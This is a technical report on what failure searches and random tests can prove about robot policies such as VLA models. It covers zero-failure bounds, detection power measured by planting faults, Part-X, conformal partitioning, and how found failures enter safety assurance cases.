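Every estimate in this section depends on the operational distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues learned theirs from videos of traffic on a Californian motorway and note that the failure probability is meaningful only if such a distribution can be estimated. Moss and colleagues chose bell curves for the runway detector and emphasize that the result depends largely on that choice. Sinha and colleagues warn that a wrong distribution could lead to overconfidence.

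A controller with a mathematical proof of success can still fail when conditions change slightly. The controller in the hill-driving test has a proof that it succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it failed 16 times in a million.

In the mug example, the estimate of 0.75% relied on records showing that 1% of attempts happen in the bad region. If the tester knew only that this share was between 0.2% and 5%, the region could cause failures in 0.15% to 3.75% of attempts, and more tests would not narrow that range.

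Some shares are easy to measure once robots are in use, because the tester can count scenes without waiting for failures. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen attempts fall in the region, its share is between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence, and the region adds between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points to the failure probability. But the early homes may differ from later ones. Until records of real use exist, a developer can report each region's failure rate separately, so that anyone with better figures can recalculate the total.

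Open-ended instructions are even harder to weight. A tester can count how often people use slang or step-by-step directions and weight the results for each style accordingly. But there is no complete list of the things people might ask a household robot to do, and any kind of request the tester leaves out gets a weight of zero.

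## What can be concluded when a search finds no failure?

A search that finds no failure is evidence only against the kinds of failure it would probably have found. It doesn't give an upper bound on the failure probability. Weighting the tests doesn't help, because with no failures the weighted estimate is zero for any weights. Pedrielli and colleagues describe falsification methods as best-effort, and say that having no guarantee when the test budget runs out is a major obstacle to using them in certification.

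### Three thousand clean tests

The zero-failure bound comes from the formula (1 − P)ⁿ, which assumes that each test has the same probability P of failing, whatever happened in earlier tests. GS and colleagues meet this condition by resetting the simulator between episodes and drawing a new starting state and new noise for each one.

In a search, test i has its own failure probability Pᵢ, which depends on where earlier results led the algorithm. The chance of a clean record is then

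(1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

If the algorithm places every test where the policy never fails, every Pᵢ is zero and the search finds no failure, however often the policy fails elsewhere.

Suppose a search varies the handle angle, the lamp height and the camera tilt, and starts with 50 random scenes. In one of them the arm lifts the mug to 10.2 cm, only 2 mm above the limit. The algorithm runs its other 2,950 tests in a box around that scene, covering a fifth of each parameter's range, and finds no failure. The box fills 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the space.

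Only the first 50 tests, which are random, support a bound on the failure rate, and it is 5.8%. Applying the formula to all 3,000 tests as if they were independent would give 0.1%, but the true rate could be much higher. The policy could fail in every scene of a region that lies outside the box and fills 3% of the space. The 50 random tests would all miss this region with a probability of 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, and the other 2,950 can't hit it. A robot that meets all scenes equally often would then fail at least 3% of the time, which is 30 times the 0.1% bound.

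Real searches can also become too narrow. Kanwal and colleagues report that the versions of their search guided by a decision tree sometimes focused too much on the dominant failure regions.

If a search chooses tests that are more likely to fail than random ones, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding none in random tests. But the lack of failures doesn't show whether the chosen tests were more likely to fail.

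The same problem occurs in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Greybox fuzzers are guided towards inputs that run new parts of the code. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input runs a path through the code that no earlier input ran, which is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk of a guided campaign. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level.

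Adaptive bias means that the chance of finding a given error rises during the search campaign. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting corrections from ecology, where researchers who find a rare species often search more closely nearby and then adjust their counts. Some search algorithms for control systems calculate their own bound, which depends on extra assumptions.

### The chance that a failure region remains

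How much a clean search, one that finds no failure, shows depends on its detection power, the chance that it would find a failure region of a given kind if one existed. Suppose that half of all policies like the one under test have such a region, and that the search finds it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 policies, 500 have the region, and the search misses it in 200. The 500 policies without the region also come out clean, so 200 of the 700 clean policies, or 29%, still have a failure region.

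In general, if p is the chance that the region exists before the search and d is the detection power, the chance after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Detection power | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

Current VLA models belong in the last column or beyond it, because they fail so often in random scenes that a tester should be almost certain failure regions exist before searching. For a better policy, the tester could estimate p as the share of earlier versions in which testers or users eventually found such a region.

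For random tests, the tester can calculate d. About 3,000 uniform tests have a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills 0.1% of the space, wherever it lies. For a search, the chance also depends on the region's position and shape. The search in the example would almost certainly find a region of that size inside its box, but would have only a 4.9% chance of finding one outside it. If the tester thought there was a 50% chance of such a region outside the box, finding no failure in the search's 3,000 tests would lower that to 49%.

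Running the same search again with new random seeds may add little. If the first search missed the failure region by bad luck, two searches with 60% power each have a combined power of 84%, and finding nothing in both lowers the chance that a failure exists from a prior of 50% to 14%. But if the scores near the region don't guide the search towards it, both searches will tend to miss it.

### Severe tests

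The principle behind the formula has a long history in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued that no number of successful predictions can prove a theory, but that a theory gains what he called corroboration when it survives serious attempts to refute it. He treated corroboration as a description of how well a theory has stood up to testing, not as the probability that it is true.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, developed this idea into an account of severe testing. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she writes that a claim has not passed a severe test if "little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it". *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes her first definition, from 1996, in which a pass is severe to the extent that it would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. For a clean search, the hypothesis is that the policy has no failure region of a given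 kind. If the policy does have one, the search is clean with probability 1 − d, so a search with high detection power is a severe test.

Mayo's account doesn't use the prior chance p. Mayo (2006) rejects the assumption that justifying a claim requires showing it to be true or probable. In the bottom right cell of the table, the search has 95% power. It counts as a severe test because only 5% of policies with the region would pass it. Yet 31% of the policies that pass have the region, because nearly all the policies searched have it.

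The 31% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen, if the value of p can be defended. If no value can be, the tester can still report the detection power, and others can combine it with their own estimate of p.

### Planting known failures

A tester can measure the power of a search by planting failures in the policy and counting how many the search finds. Software engineers call this mutation testing. For the mug, a small program between the policy and the motors could loosen the gripper whenever the handle points away from the arm and the lamp is low. The tester knows exactly where this failure region is. They run the whole search on the altered policy, then repeat the process with other planted failures.

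If a search finds 18 of 20 planted failures, its observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% lower confidence bound on its power (the chance that it finds a failure that exists) is only about 72%. A search with 72% power would find 18 or more about 5% of the time. A search that finds nothing lowers a 50% prior chance of a failure region to 9% if its power is 90%, but only to 22% if its power is 72%.

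To support a power of 95%, the search would have to find 59 out of 59 planted failures. If each search takes 3,000 simulated runs of 20 seconds, the 59 searches would take one simulator 41 days, although many simulators could share the work.

The tester should count a planted failure as found only if the search reports a failure inside the planted region. Otherwise a search that reports simulator artifacts everywhere would get a perfect score. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) includes a similar condition, that a severe test should be likely to find evidence of a flaw if and only if the flaw exists.

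The measured power also holds only for the procedure used to measure it. Rubin (2025) argues, in a paper on preregistered research, that deviations from a planned procedure can reduce severity by an unknown amount. If a tester changes the robustness score halfway through the real search, the power measured with the old score no longer applies.

### What studies have measured so far

No published study appears to have measured a search's detection power for a VLA model in this way. The nearest work is on smaller learned controllers. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected mistakes that developers had reported online and planted similar ones, such as too little training, in simulated controllers. They trained ten normal copies of each controller and ten copies with each mistake, then counted how often a set of tests showed a faulty copy failing significantly more often than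 the normal copy it was paired with.

They compared two sets of tests. The weak set contained the 50 conditions, out of 200 random ones, that the normal controller handled most comfortably. For the strong set, a neural network trained to predict failures picked 100 conditions that looked difficult. The average share of faulty copies that each set exposed was:

| Task | Learning algorithm | Weak set | Strong set |
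|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

The same method of choosing difficult tests exposed 95% of the faulty copies in one case and 10% in another. Even on the same parking task, the share fell from 95% to 53% when the controller was trained with a different learning algorithm. A tester therefore can't assume that the method will expose the same share of faulty copies for one policy as for another.

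These scores measure whether tests can reveal that a controller is worse than its normal twin. They are also not quite detection powers, because a search for a small failure region has no twin for comparison.

Other studies test parts of a robot's software. In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) plant faults in robots' object-recognition networks by randomly switching off some neurons while the networks run. They then check whether a set of test images reveals missed objects or detections of objects that aren't there.

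Many planted faults are useless for measurement. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) explains that random edits to a robot program often produce a command that the robot rejects at once, so every test catches the fault, or leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so no test can. Thomas and colleagues excluded both extremes, discarding any faulty copy that failed in more than 90% of the training conditions that its normal counterpart handled.

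### Planted failures may be too easy

The main objection to this method is that a search may find planted failures much more easily than natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 16 test programs for more than 80 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs (85%), but none of the 50 natural bugs known from public vulnerability reports. Most of the planted bugs were close to the code that ordinary inputs run through.

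If a tester assumes a power of 85% and a prior chance of a bug of 50%, a clean result lowers the chance that a bug remains to 13%. But finding none of 50 natural bugs supports a power of at most 5.8%, and at 5.8% a clean result lowers that chance only to about 49%.

The choice of planted faults had a similar effect on the learned controllers. On the spacecraft task with PPO, the weak tests exposed 8% of the faulty copies made by Thomas and colleagues' tool but 83% of those made by an older tool, although the two tools count successes slightly differently. Weak tests can therefore look strong if the planted faults are obvious.

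One reply is to use natural failures that developers have already found and fixed. *Magma*, a set of test programs for fuzzers, contains real bugs that its developers put back into newer versions of the software by undoing the original fixes. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three fuzzers, each running for 24 hours per program, together triggered 43 of the 127 bugs. The best fuzzer alone triggered 40 and the worst 10.

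Magma records separately whether an input reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug. The fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs but failed to trigger 34 of those, because they never ran the faulty code in the state that causes the error. A robot tester could make the same distinction. More repeats would help if the search tested scenes inside a failure region and the policy happened to succeed in all of them, but the search itself needs to change if it never tested that region.

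When the Magma team updated the programs in their benchmark, 57 of the previous version's 138 old bugs no longer fitted the changed code. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) studies whether such a benchmark can stay fair over time. It also describes a set of about 8,000 planted bugs, of which five fuzzers triggered only 8%, so planted bugs are not always easy to find.

Developers can't undo a single repair in a neural network as programmers can in code, because retraining changes the whole network, but they can keep earlier versions of a policy. If users reported that last year's version dropped mugs beside the sink, the tester can run the search on that version and check whether it finds that failure. The search may find other failures first, so it must continue until it finds the reported one or uses up the budget set for the real search.

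Bundt and colleagues warn that testing a search on known bugs may favour techniques similar to those that found the bugs. Failures that users reported are therefore better test cases than those an earlier search found. But there may be few of them, and finding nine out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search's power is at least 61%.

Finding natural failures depends on the success checker as well as the search. Navasardyan and colleagues note that staged failures can leave recognizable traces, while natural ones are often harder to notice, as when a gripper looks closed but never touches the object. If the checker records such a run as a success, the search has produced a failure but does not report it.

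### Search first, then test at random

The simplest way to get a valid bound is to keep the search separate from the tests that support the numerical claim:

1. **Freeze the policy.** Its weights, the rest of the robot's software and the rule for success must not change from here on.
2. **Run the search.** If it finds a failure that the developer repairs, the repaired policy is a new one, and the process starts again.
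3. **Run fresh random tests.** The tester fixes their number in advance and draws each scenario independently from the operational distribution, ignoring the search results.
4. **Calculate the bound from the fresh tests alone.**

Because the fresh scenarios don't depend on the search, each one fails with probability P and the zero-failure formula applies again. After 300 fresh tests without a failure, the bound on P is 1.0%. Adding 2,950 failure-free searched tests to the count would not justify lowering the bound to 0.09%, because the search chose those scenarios.

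If one of the 300 fresh tests fails, the bound rises to 1.6%. The tester must report that result and not start again in the hope of a clean set. For example, it takes 59 clean tests to show that the failure probability is below 5%. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59. If the tester allows ten attempts at the 59 tests without changing the policy, the chance that at least one attempt is clean rises to 39%.

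*RoboLineage* (2026) uses a similar separation in a system that chooses which new demonstrations to collect based on a policy's failures. Each of three rounds uses 30 diagnostic trials to guide the choice, and the final policy then gets an independent test of 60 trials. The diagnostic trials can't bias the final figure, because no result from the final test influences the training.

Keeping the search separate from the random tests weakens the bound on the failure rate. If 3,000 simulated tests are available and the search uses 2,000, the remaining 1,000 give a bound of 0.3% at best, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were random. The bound holds only for the simulator. On hardware, 300 fresh tests would take about six days at the pace Gläßer and colleagues reported for Spot.

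A search that finds no failure adds evidence about regions that the fresh random tests would probably miss. Suppose there is a 50% prior chance that the policy always fails in some region that makes up 0.1% of real use. The 300 fresh tests have a 26% chance of hitting that region, so if they find no failure, the chance that it exists falls only to 43%. If the search has been measured to find such regions 72% of the time, and its misses are independent of the fresh tests' misses, then finding no failure with either method lowers the chance to 17%.

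The search also helps with rare but severe failures. If the gripper closes on a person's hand in 0.01% of attempts, 300 fresh tests have a 3% chance of showing it. A search that uses the distance to the hand as its score can steer towards such cases, and its lowest score is useful even if the search finds no failure. If the gripper must stay at least 5 cm from any hand and the closest it came during the search was 5.2 cm, the developer has a reason to change the policy before anyone gets hurt.

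## Which methods can bound the failures a search has missed?

A few methods can bound the failures that a search has missed, but each relies on an assumption about how the score behaves between tests or how the tester sampled the tests. These assumptions can hold for simulated control systems with two or three parameters. Most of them fail for vision-language-action (VLA) models, and the method based on the one that still holds provides little more than random testing does.

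### If the score changes slowly

The simplest method assumes that the robustness score can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose that moving the lamp by 1 cm changes the mug's lifting score by at most 0.5 cm. The test with the lamp at 80 cm scored +9, so the score can't fall to zero until the lamp has moved 18 cm, which rules out failure at every height between 62 and 98 cm. The test at 40 cm scored only +3, so it rules out failure only between 34 and 46 cm. In general, a test with a positive score m rules out failure at every point closer than m/L, where L is the assumed maximum rate of change.

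If the rate is right, this is a proof: no scenario in the cleared range can fail. But the number of tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and every point must have a test within 0.1 of it on each axis. This takes five values per axis, so d parameters need 5ᵈ tests:

| Parameters | Tests | Simulator time at 20 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 8 minutes |
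| 5 | 3,125 | 17 hours |
| 8 | 390,625 | 90 days |
| 25 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 190 billion years |

Zhao and colleagues' scenes have 25 parameters. Even these counts assume that the policy passes every test by enough margin to rule out failures nearby. If it barely passed a test, more tests would be needed around that point.

The tester also needs to know how fast the score can change. The fastest change seen between tests is only a lower limit, because the score may change faster somewhere else. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about surrogate models. Systematic sampling could prove that a system is safe if a surrogate's error never exceeded a known limit, but such surrogates are hard to obtain.

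### Clearing a region with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process, the surrogate model used in Bayesian optimization, replaces the fixed rate with a range of plausible scores. The tester clears a scenario if its lowest plausible score, μ − bσ, is above zero. Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation, and b sets how cautious the tester is.

With b = 2, the lamp tests at 40 and 80 cm clear every height from about 32 to 100 cm, but not 20 cm, where the next test failed. This result depends on the length scale, which the example set at 20 cm. With a length scale of 10 cm, the lowest plausible score at 60 cm would be −1.9, and the tester couldn't clear that height. Two tests are not enough to tell which length scale is right.

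The choice of b matters too. Two standard deviations give about 98% confidence for one scenario, but a region contains many scenarios and is safe only if all of them are. With b = 3, the lowest plausible score at 60 cm is −1.1 even with the longer length scale.

### How Part-X works

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, fits a separate Gaussian process to each of many boxes. It starts with the whole space as one undecided box and repeats four steps:

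1. **Sample.** Each undecided box gets at least 10 spread-out tests, then 10 more chosen by expected improvement, which favours scenarios likely to beat the lowest score so far.
2. **Predict the extremes.** The algorithm fits the model and estimates the lowest and highest plausible scores in the box by checking the model at many random points.
3. **Label.** A box is satisfying if its lowest plausible score is above zero, violating if its highest is below zero, and undecided otherwise.
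4. **Split.** The algorithm cuts each undecided box in half along a randomly chosen parameter.

In each round, the algorithm runs another 100 tests in the labelled boxes, mostly where the model predicts a higher probability of failure. If the new results contradict a label, the box becomes undecided again. The search ends when the tests run out, or when every box has a label or is too small to split.

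Part-X can also grade tests that another tool has chosen. It splits the space into boxes and labels them without running new tests, and it stops splitting a box that contains fewer than 10 tests. For example, the search in the previous section ran 50 random tests and then 2,950 in one small corner. Outside that corner, Part-X would stop splitting when each box still covered about a fifth of the space, which would show how little the search had explored.

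### What the theorem guarantees

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a bound on the volume that Part-X labels wrongly. For each labelled box, they calculate

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

where n is the number of tests in the box, p is a probability taken from the box's Gaussian process, and α is the error risk allowed at that level of splitting. The wrongly labelled volume stays within the tester's tolerance with a probability of at least the product of (1 − δ) over all the boxes.

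This guarantee is weak with a realistic number of tests. In the most favourable case, p = 1, a box with 100 tests and α = 0.05 has a δ of 13.2%. Ten such boxes give a guaranteed probability of 24%. Fifty boxes, which would use all 5,000 tests in the paper's experiments, give less than 0.1%. To reach 95% with 50 boxes, each would need about 23,600 tests, or 1.2 million in total.

The proof also relies on conditions that Part-X doesn't meet. It treats the settings of the Gaussian process as known, but Part-X estimates them from the tests. It also uses a theorem from learning theory that requires independent random tests, but expected improvement chooses each test based on earlier ones.

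### Test functions and a diving aircraft

In practice, Part-X can be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. Pedrielli and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of three mathematical functions with two inputs, where a negative value counts as a failure. The table gives the failing share of the space:

| Function | Random sampling | Part-X, from its surrogate models | Part-X, violating plus undecided boxes |
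|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| Goldstein-Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The values in the third column are close to those from random sampling, but they rely on the models' predictions inside boxes that Part-X could not label. The last column counts everything that Part-X has not cleared. For the Goldstein-Price function, which has only two inputs, that total was still almost four times the true failing share after up to 5,000 tests.

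The second experiment tested a simulated F-16 with a system that should pull it out of a dive. The inputs were the aircraft's starting roll, pitch and yaw angles, and it failed if it hit the ground within 15 seconds. The paper's failure volumes appear to be in cubic radians, because as shares of the space they would be too small to match the number of failures that random testing found. Divided by the size of the space, they give these shares:

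| Starting altitude | Part-X runs with a failure | Random runs with a failure | Part-X estimate | Random estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.038% | 0.018% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.026% | 0 |
| 2,338.6 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.022% | 0 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.00003% | 0 |

Part-X was better than random testing at finding rare failures, but its estimates of how common they are were less reliable. It estimated that 0.026% of scenarios fail at 2,338.4 feet. At that rate, the 250,000 random tests that Pedrielli and colleagues report would have produced about 65 failures, but they produced none. The estimate was too high, which is safer than being too low.

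Neither method found a failure at 2,338.6 feet, so this row is the most relevant to what a search proves when it finds no failures. The upper end of Part-X's interval is 0.067%, which comes from the spread of estimates across the 50 runs, not from the theorem. Five thousand random tests without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.06% with no assumption about smoothness. Part-X also maps where the remaining risk is, so the engineer knows where to test next.

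### Upper bounds of zero

Pedrielli and colleagues published a journal version of Part-X in 2023. They suggest using the estimate to decide when a campaign has run enough tests, and leave systems with varying outcomes to future work.

The most recent published results are in a yearly competition for falsification tools, which Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe. Part-X was the only method to supply probabilistic guarantees, with results carried over from 2025. It had a budget of 2,000 tests per run and made ten runs per requirement. For several requirements it gave an upper bound of zero on the failing volume, although failures exist:

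| Requirement | Part-X runs with a failure | Part-X upper bound | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it (fixed input format) | 10 of 10 | 0 | Random testing found a failure after 74 tests on average |
| Five cars in a line all keep a minimum gap (fixed input format) | 10 of 10 | 0 | Random testing found failures in 6 of 10 runs |
| The gap between the last two cars regularly opens up (fixed input format) | 0 of 10 | 0 | A reinforcement learning tool found failures in 8 of 10 runs |

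In the first row, random testing suggests that more than 1% of the space fails, but an engineer who relied on the bound would have concluded that none of it does. The bounds can also be far too high. For a requirement on the car's speed, Part-X gave a range of 3.4% to 19.7%, while random testing needed 472 tests on average to find a failure, which implies that about 0.2% of the space fails. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these figures in depth.

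The number of parameters is a likely cause of the results for the two requirements on lines of cars. The throttle and brake each have 20 settings over time, for 40 parameters in total. Splitting the range of every parameter in half once would produce about a trillion boxes. Each new box needs at least 20 tests, so 2,000 tests allow only about 100 boxes.

### Partitioning with conformal prediction

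Fan and colleagues also split the space into boxes, but they use conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the score. It measures a surrogate's errors on tests not used to train it, then uses those errors to set a margin.

Suppose the tester runs 100 random scenes from one box and uses 50 to fit a surrogate. The other 50 are used to measure the surrogate's prediction errors. For 95% coverage, the margin d is the 49th smallest error, because 51 × 0.95 rounds up to 49. The score of a new scene from the same box then lies within d of its prediction at least 95% of the time. If d is 2.5 cm and the surrogate's lowest prediction in the box is +4 cm, the lowest plausible score is +1.5 cm and the method labels the box safe. If the range of plausible scores includes zero, the method splits the box and draws new tests in each part.

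A safe label here allows up to 5% of the box's scenes to fail, so the box could easily contain a failure region that fills 0.1% of it. The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. With plain pass-or-fail results, a box could still be labeled safe after one failure in the 50 held-out tests, although the standard calculation for one failure in 50 random tests gives an upper bound of 9.1% at 95% confidence. The average also includes boxes that never get a safe label, so the guarantee is weaker for the boxes that do.

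Fan and colleagues state that the method gives the required guarantee with any number of tests, but below a minimum number the valid margin is infinite. A finite margin at 95% coverage requires at least 19 held-out errors, or 38 tests per box. Their experiments on a simulated artificial pancreas used ten tests per box, which left five held-out errors, enough for at most 83% coverage. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the method labelled the entire space safe, while direct sampling found that 6.6% of it was unsafe.

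The other experiments used 100 tests per box and had two parameters each:

| System | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving up a hill | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Neural network keeping a car in its lane | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

The lane-keeping network is the closest of these systems to a VLA model because it is a learned policy, though its input is a handful of numbers rather than images. The hill-driving result needed 364 boxes, which means at least 36,400 tests. On the F-16, the labels matched direct sampling poorly. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the score, which rises and falls so irregularly there that the method marks mixed areas as unsafe. One of their splitting rules cuts every parameter at once, so a single split in a 25-parameter space would create 33.5 million boxes.

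### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | Assumption | What it bounds | Workable number of parameters | Outcomes that vary between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of change | The score never changes faster than L | Clears every scenario near a test | About 5 | Not allowed |
| Gaussian-process bounds | The score follows the model, with correct settings | The lowest plausible score | A few | Allowed if the tester knows the size of the noise |
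| Part-X | The same within each box | Wrongly labelled volume | 2 or 3 | Not allowed |
| Conformal partitioning | Independent draws from a known distribution | The share of draws from a box that fail | 2 to 4 if boxes need splitting | Allowed by the mathematics, though Fan and colleagues assume fixed outcomes |
| Random tests in each box | Independent draws from a known distribution | The failure probability in each box | Any number, if there are few boxes | Allowed |

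A small failing volume can still cause many failures in real use, as in the kitchen with the badly mounted lamp and camera. The last two methods can directly bound the probability of failure in real use if the tester draws scenes from the operational distribution.

### Do the assumptions hold for VLA models?

Failures of VLA models can appear abruptly. For example, an arm might lift a mug to 25 cm from one position but leave it on the table when it starts 1 mm further left. The score drops from +15 to −10 within that millimetre, so L is at least 25 cm per millimetre. A test that scores +15 then rules out failures only within 0.6 mm of the tested position. Covering a 60 by 40 cm table would take about 167,000 tests for the mug's position alone.

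Pass-or-fail results cause a different problem for Part-X. If all 20 tests in a box succeed and each scores +1, the formula that estimates the model's variance gives zero. The lowest plausible score is then also +1, so Part-X labels the box satisfying with no remaining uncertainty. But 20 random tests have a 36% chance of missing a failure region that fills 5% of the box. The pass-or-fail model that Moss and colleagues use avoids this problem by predicting a chance of failure, but that prediction is an estimate, not a bound on what the search missed.

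If outcomes vary between runs, a single success doesn't rule out failure even in the same scene. The tester could assume that the failure probability f(x) changes smoothly with x, but measuring it takes many repeated rollouts.

A rate of change also has no meaning between two objects or two sentences. A tester can run Part-X separately for each object, but not for every possible sentence. Conformal prediction is the exception because it needs only a surrogate that accepts objects and words as inputs and independent draws from a realistic distribution of instructions.

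No published study appears to have used these methods to clear a region of scenarios for a VLA model. Recent work applies conformal methods while the robot is running:

- *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a warning system for a camera-guided quadcopter policy from 30 unsafe and 100 safe simulated flights, with a limit on how often it misses danger.
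- *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lets a VLA model that samples several possible movements decline to act. At a target of 5%, the promised limit held in 86% of resampled splits of the data.
- *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) limits how often a robot switches to a reworded instruction when the original would have worked better.

These guards may prevent some failures, but they don't show which scenarios are safe before the robot runs.

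For a VLA model, the most dependable option is random testing within a few boxes that the tester chooses in advance. In the archive example, the boxes could be the 40 combinations of eight handle directions and five lamp heights. In each box, the tester draws everything else, including the wording of the instruction, at random from real use. If the tester runs 131 tests in each box and all of them succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 5% in all 40 boxes at once. These 5,240 rollouts would take about 29 hours in one simulator, or about 105 days on hardware at the pace Gläßer and colleagues reported for Spot.

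## How do found failures count in a safety assessment?

A confirmed failure defeats any claim it contradicts in the developer's assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then has to change the robot, change the claim or explain why the risk is acceptable, and each of these needs new evidence.

### An assurance case for the mug robot

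The top claim could be that the arm is safe and reliable enough to handle mugs in home kitchens. Four narrower claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The declared operating domain matches real kitchens | Lamp heights and table sizes from a survey of homes |
| The arm drops the mug in at most 1% of attempts | Random tests drawn from real use |
| No condition inside the domain makes the arm drop the mug often | A search, with reruns of everything it found |
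| A dropped mug or a stray movement injures nobody | Force measurements and tests of the emergency stop |

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), each step of such an argument links a claim to the claims or evidence below it and gives a written justification. A step can also carry a side claim, for example that the lower claims leave nothing out. If a lower claim lacks support, so does every claim above it.

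Anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach a defeater, which states what might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

| Type | What it attacks | Mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The arm drops the mug when the lamp is low |
| Undermining | The evidence | The success checker misses drops that the gripper hides from the camera |
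| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The random tests came from a benchmark, so they don't show how often the arm fails in homes |

A failure found by search is a rebutting defeater, meaning it is evidence that the safety claim is false. A search that finds no failures gives the claim some support, but that support can be undercut because the policy may have failures that the search could not find.

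Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* that a claim in an assurance case becomes more credible as the developer eliminates defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, with defeaters as a critical commentary on it, but they compare the role of defeaters to that of falsification in science. Under either approach, the developer must answer every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the developer has dismissed each one or accepted it as a residual doubt.

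### Which claim the failure defeats

Suppose the search finds the weakness from the earlier example. The handle points away and the lamp is low in 1% of real attempts, and the arm drops the mug in 75% of those. That finding would disprove the claim that no condition makes the arm drop the mug often.

The claim that the robot drops at most 1% of mugs may still be true. The bad region contributes 0.75 percentage points to the drop rate, which leaves 0.25 points for all other scenes. Showing with 95% confidence that the other scenes stay within that limit takes about 1,185 random tests outside the region, all without a drop. Had the failure not been known, 299 random tests without a drop would have been enough to support the whole claim at the same confidence.

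Before changing anything, the developer can try to refute the failure, for example by showing that it is a simulator artifact. If the real arm holds the mug in all 20 trials of the same scene, its failure chance there is below 13.9% with 95% confidence. This refutes the simulator's figure of 75%, but the scene could still be worse than average. In Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, the real trials support a second defeater against the first. If the second defeater holds, the original claim stands, and the dispute stays on file for later assessors.

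### Four responses to one failure

If the real arm drops the mug too, the developer can change the system, add a runtime monitor or accept a residual risk, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, also lists restricting what the system may do.

The developer could **narrow the operating domain** by declaring that the arm is not for kitchens where the lamp hangs low. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a developer who excludes a condition must argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk (UL, 2023). For example, if a vehicle's domain excludes snow, the safety case must still cover unforecast snow by showing that the vehicle can stop safely and that this will happen rarely.

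For the mug robot, the developer would need evidence that the rule works in practice. If installers find and raise nine out of ten low lamps, the region's share of real use falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its contribution to the failure probability falls from 0.75% to 0.075%. Without such evidence, the developer has only changed the manual and can't assume that fewer mugs will break. Earlier random tests inside the narrower domain still count because the policy has not changed. But the developer must draw the boundary from the search results, because drawing it to exclude failures in the random tests would make the policy look safer than it is.

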